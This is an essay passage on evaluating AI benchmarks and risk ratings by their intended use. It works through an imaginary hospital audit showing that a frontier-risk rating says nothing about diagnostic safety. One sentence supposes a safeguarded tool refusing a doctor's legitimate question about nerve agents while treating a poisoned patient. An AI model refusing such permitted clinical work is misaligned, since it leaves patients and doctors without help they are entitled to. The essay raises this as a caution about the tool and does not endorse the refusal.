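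### From a score to a decision

Educational psychologists have long worried about the misuse of test scores. An arithmetic exam may measure arithmetic well and still be a poor way to select nurses. Samuel Messick argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, including the consequences of using it. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure called argument-based validity, which requires anyone who relies on a score to write down the claims that lead from the score to the decision, then test each one.

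Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's procedure to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark's user first states exactly what they want to infer from the score and lists the conditions that would make this inference sound. The user then gathers evidence for and against each condition and narrows the inference to fit the evidence.

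The error rate on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers later rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way. Models did 11 to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores are therefore evidence that one model is better than another at this kind of task, but not that the best model will mislabel only 3.57% of new photographs.

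An accurate score can still be a bad basis for a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three further conditions from Kane: the decision rule must reflect how good or bad the outcomes would be, be fair to the relevant groups, and not have undesirable effects on the wider system. A school exam can fail the last condition if teachers stop teaching anything that is not on it. All three conditions require value judgements.

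Many AI benchmarks are flawed before anyone uses them to make a decision. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that supports an old complaint that developers mostly fail to define what they are measuring or to show that their test measures it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks, including some for safety. Tests of the same property should broadly agree, and tests of different properties should not agree too closely. For instance, if a "safety" score just tracked a model's general ability, a buyer would learn little about safety from it.

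Evidence about AI also tends to come from separate studies by different groups, which someone later combines into one argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes checking each link in that argument. For example, one study might show that a model answers medical exam questions well, and another that doctors with good advice make fewer mistakes. Even if both are right, they don't show that the model gives doctors good advice, because an exam question already contains the relevant facts and a real patient's notes may not.

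### Adequate for what?

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) judges a scientific model by whether it suits its intended use. She considers a model adequate for a purpose if a certain kind of user, applying it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose. The likelihood required can depend on how important the purpose is.

A very accurate model can therefore be inadequate. Its equations may be too complex for the user to find the explanation in them, or its method may magnify ordinary errors in the data. Parker describes researchers who needed to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. They had to test many policies within a five-year programme, so they needed a fast model. They also valued one that was transparent and easy to adapt, because they planned to explore the options with the people affected. A slower, more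 detailed model could have been worse for this job.

The researchers checked, among other things, whether their model correctly showed when past water levels in key lakes had become high or low enough to cause damage. They answered yes to a series of such questions and concluded that the model was adequate. Parker points out that they never explained why those answers were enough. An assessor who combines several scores into one rating without justifying her rule for combining them makes the same omission.

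Parker distinguishes direct tests from indirect ones. Forecasters can test a wind-power model directly by comparing its predictions with the power the turbines produce. Testing a model of a nuclear accident that way would require an accident, so scientists check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. This evidence is weaker if, for example, those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills.

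### An illustration: the hospital audit

The following audit combines the three methods. The hospital and its figures are imaginary, but the framework is real.

An emergency department wants to buy a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors from the notes a nurse types about each patient. The tool is built on one of OpenAI's models, and the supplier's brochure says OpenAI rated that model below High in every category of its Preparedness Framework. The hospital's buying committee treats this as evidence that the tool is safe for patients.

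The auditor first asks the committee what it means by "safe". The committee agrees that doctors who use the tool should miss fewer serious conditions than they do now. About 2,000 patients a year arrive with such a condition, and doctors miss it in 100 of them, or 5%. Many of the doctors are junior and work at night, and a fifth of the patients need an interpreter.

She then lists the main value choices behind the rating:

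| OpenAI's choice | A reason for it | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm means mass casualties or enormous economic damage | The worst risks get enough attention | One missed heart attack does not count |
| The tracked categories are weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | These are plausible routes to severe harm | The rating includes no test of diagnosis |
| The danger must be new since about 2021 | The framework is about what advanced AI adds | Missed diagnoses are an old problem |
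| The harm must be immediate or impossible to repair | Society has time to correct slower harms | Doctors' gradual loss of skill does not count |

These choices suit OpenAI's purpose for the framework, but they leave out nearly everything that could go wrong in an emergency department, including bad suggestions, worse suggestions for some groups, and leaked medical records. The rating would be the same if the tool doubled the number of missed conditions to 200 a year or halved it to 50.

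Next she varies the threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a lower one, more than 50 deaths in a single incident, but misdiagnoses usually harm one patient at a time. Even if OpenAI lowered the threshold to a single death, the committee would learn nothing about misdiagnosis from the rating, because the tests behind it don't cover the model's diagnoses.

The committee's own weights do affect which tool wins. It is also considering a second tool, whose model OpenAI rated High for biology and released with safeguards. The committee gives the first tool 100 points for its rating and the second 60. On a set of past cases from another hospital, the first scores 40 and the second 90. The first tool wins by 76 to 72 if the rating has 60% of the weight, but the second wins by 78 to 64 if the rating has 40%. The first tool leads only when the rating has more than about 56% of the weight.

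A model with a reassuring rating might even make poor diagnoses, since one that knows too little biology to help a weapon-maker may also know too little to help a doctor. The second tool's safeguards might make it refuse a question about nerve agents from a doctor treating a poisoned patient.

The auditor now sets out the committee's argument in Kane's manner:

1. OpenAI's tests measured the model's dangerous capabilities accurately.
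2. The supplier's tool has the same capabilities as the model that OpenAI tested.
3. The tool is therefore unlikely to help anyone cause thousands of deaths.
4. It is therefore unlikely to harm a patient in this department.
5. The hospital should therefore use it.

The second claim needs checking, because suppliers often modify a model before selling it. But the argument fails at the step from the third claim to the fourth. More evidence about weapons would not help, because on Kane's account strong support for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness in another.

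The auditor also consults doctors, nurses and former patients. Saltelli and colleagues advise giving lay participants information in stages, so she presents examples of good and bad suggestions before the statistics. Patients who needed an interpreter tell her that the nurses' notes about them were often only a line long. They want a separate limit for their group, and the hospital's board agrees that the tool must miss no more than 5% of serious conditions, measured separately for patients with an interpreter and for the rest.

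Her verdict is that the rating is unfit as evidence of patient safety. It could still help with other decisions:

| Use of the rating | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the tool is safe for patients | Unfit | OpenAI's rating does not cover diagnosis |
| Deciding how strictly to isolate the tool from the hospital's network | Fit with conditions | OpenAI tests cyber capabilities, but the hospital must confirm that the rating applies to this version and test its own defences |
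| Finding out whether OpenAI's policy requires special safeguards before release | Fit | OpenAI wrote the framework for this purpose |

To check patient safety, the hospital runs the first tool for a three-month trial. Staff compare its suggestions, which doctors do not see, with the final diagnoses. The tool misses 20 of 500 serious conditions (4%), compared with 5% for doctors. But it misses 12 of the 100 among patients with an interpreter (12%) and 8 of the other 400 (2%), so it exceeds the board's limit.

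In Parker's terms, this is still an indirect test, because it shows what the tool does alone and not what tired doctors do with its suggestions. For a direct test, the hospital would have to let doctors see the suggestions while a senior colleague checked their decisions. It should not do that until the supplier has fixed the problem with short notes.

### The auditor's own values

The hospital's auditor steered the committee towards missed conditions. An auditor more concerned about privacy might have started with medical records and reached a different view of the tool. Saltelli and colleagues concede that sensitivity auditing can also address the wrong question. They recommend involving an "extended peer community", meaning anyone who wants to help resolve the issue, with or without formal credentials. An auditor can still influence the result by choosing whom to invite.

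It helps that both sides in a dispute can use the same rules. Lo Piano and colleagues argue that each then has to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. As another remedy, Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest making social and ethical aims part of an assessment's goals. The board did this when, before the trial, it set a separate limit for patients with an interpreter. Anyone could challenge that limit, which would have been much harder if the auditor had privately weighed fairness against accuracy after seeing the results.

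Some verdicts also depend little on the auditor's values. People disagree about how to weigh privacy against missed diagnoses, but people with almost any view of patient safety would agree that a test of weapons knowledge is poor evidence of how well a system detects heart attacks.

### Audits as cover

A company could easily turn a value audit into one of the "rituals of verification" that Michael Power described in *The Audit Society* (1999). It could pay a friendly auditor, announce that it had followed all seven rules, and change nothing, which would make a bad framework look better than it did before.

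The best reply is that audits can also discredit a bad calculation. In Belgium, experts and other interested people met to examine an estimate of what a large nuclear accident would cost. They found 30 assumptions and picked out the six most critical steps in the calculation, most of which they judged questionable. They concluded that the method could not produce a plausible figure. An audit deserves trust only if it can reach this kind of result, so the auditor should say in advance what would lead to a verdict of "unfit" and be free to publish that verdict.

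Opponents of regulation can also misuse an audit to attack a sound framework. Saltelli and colleagues recall that tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking and that, by one account, American industry did the same for beryllium, a toxic metal. An auditor who finds an uncertainty should therefore ask whether resolving it could change the decision. If no plausible answer would change it, the uncertainty does not justify delaying the decision.

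### What makers owe to users

Parker argues that calling a model inadequate for one purpose in one setting is not a general criticism of it, and that the best remedy may be to change the method or the circumstances. She is answering the complaint that her approach blames good models for other people's failures. A similar complaint could be made about calling OpenAI's rating "unfit" because a hospital misread it, since OpenAI does not present its ratings as evidence that a model can diagnose patients.

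This leaves open who should do the checking. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who use the data are not the people who generated them. Published ratings have the same problem, since OpenAI can't know everyone who will quote them. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask benchmark makers to stay in close contact with users and explain their design choices.

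It would be fair to expect makers to state the intended use and warn against misuses they can foresee, and to expect anyone who adopts a rating for a new purpose to justify it. OpenAI already explains that the framework is about severe harm. It could add that a rating is not evidence of safety in medical use. In the hospital's case, though, the supplier deserves more of the blame, because it knew who would read the brochure.

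### Do audits change anything?

There is little evidence that value audits lead makers to change their frameworks. The European Commission and a science advice body of European academies have recommended sensitivity auditing in their guidelines, so officials accept the method, but this doesn't show that anyone has revised a framework because of it. In 2006, researchers called for tests of how much PISA's rankings depend on modelling choices, and according to Lo Piano and colleagues, nobody had responded by 2022. Stakeholders largely rejected the Belgian accident estimate as a guide to policy, but they were its users rather than its makers.

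Climate science offers a more encouraging example. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists re-examined a new generation of climate models. Because they judged the models by purpose, they gave some less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. However, they were checking tools from their own field and had less reason to resist than a company with a product to sell.

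Audits of commercial products can work too. In 2018, researchers named three companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in photographs. Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for this group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first audit still had error rates of 23% and 31%. Audits of risk frameworks may put less pressure on companies, because a high error rate is embarrassing and easy to understand, while few customers will ask which baseline a framework uses.

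Lo Piano and colleagues expect modellers to adopt sensitivity auditing mainly out of necessity, if the public stops trusting their numbers. Legal duties can make change necessary sooner. OpenAI restored manipulation as a covered risk about a year after critics objected to its removal, in the document it wrote to meet Californian and European rules.
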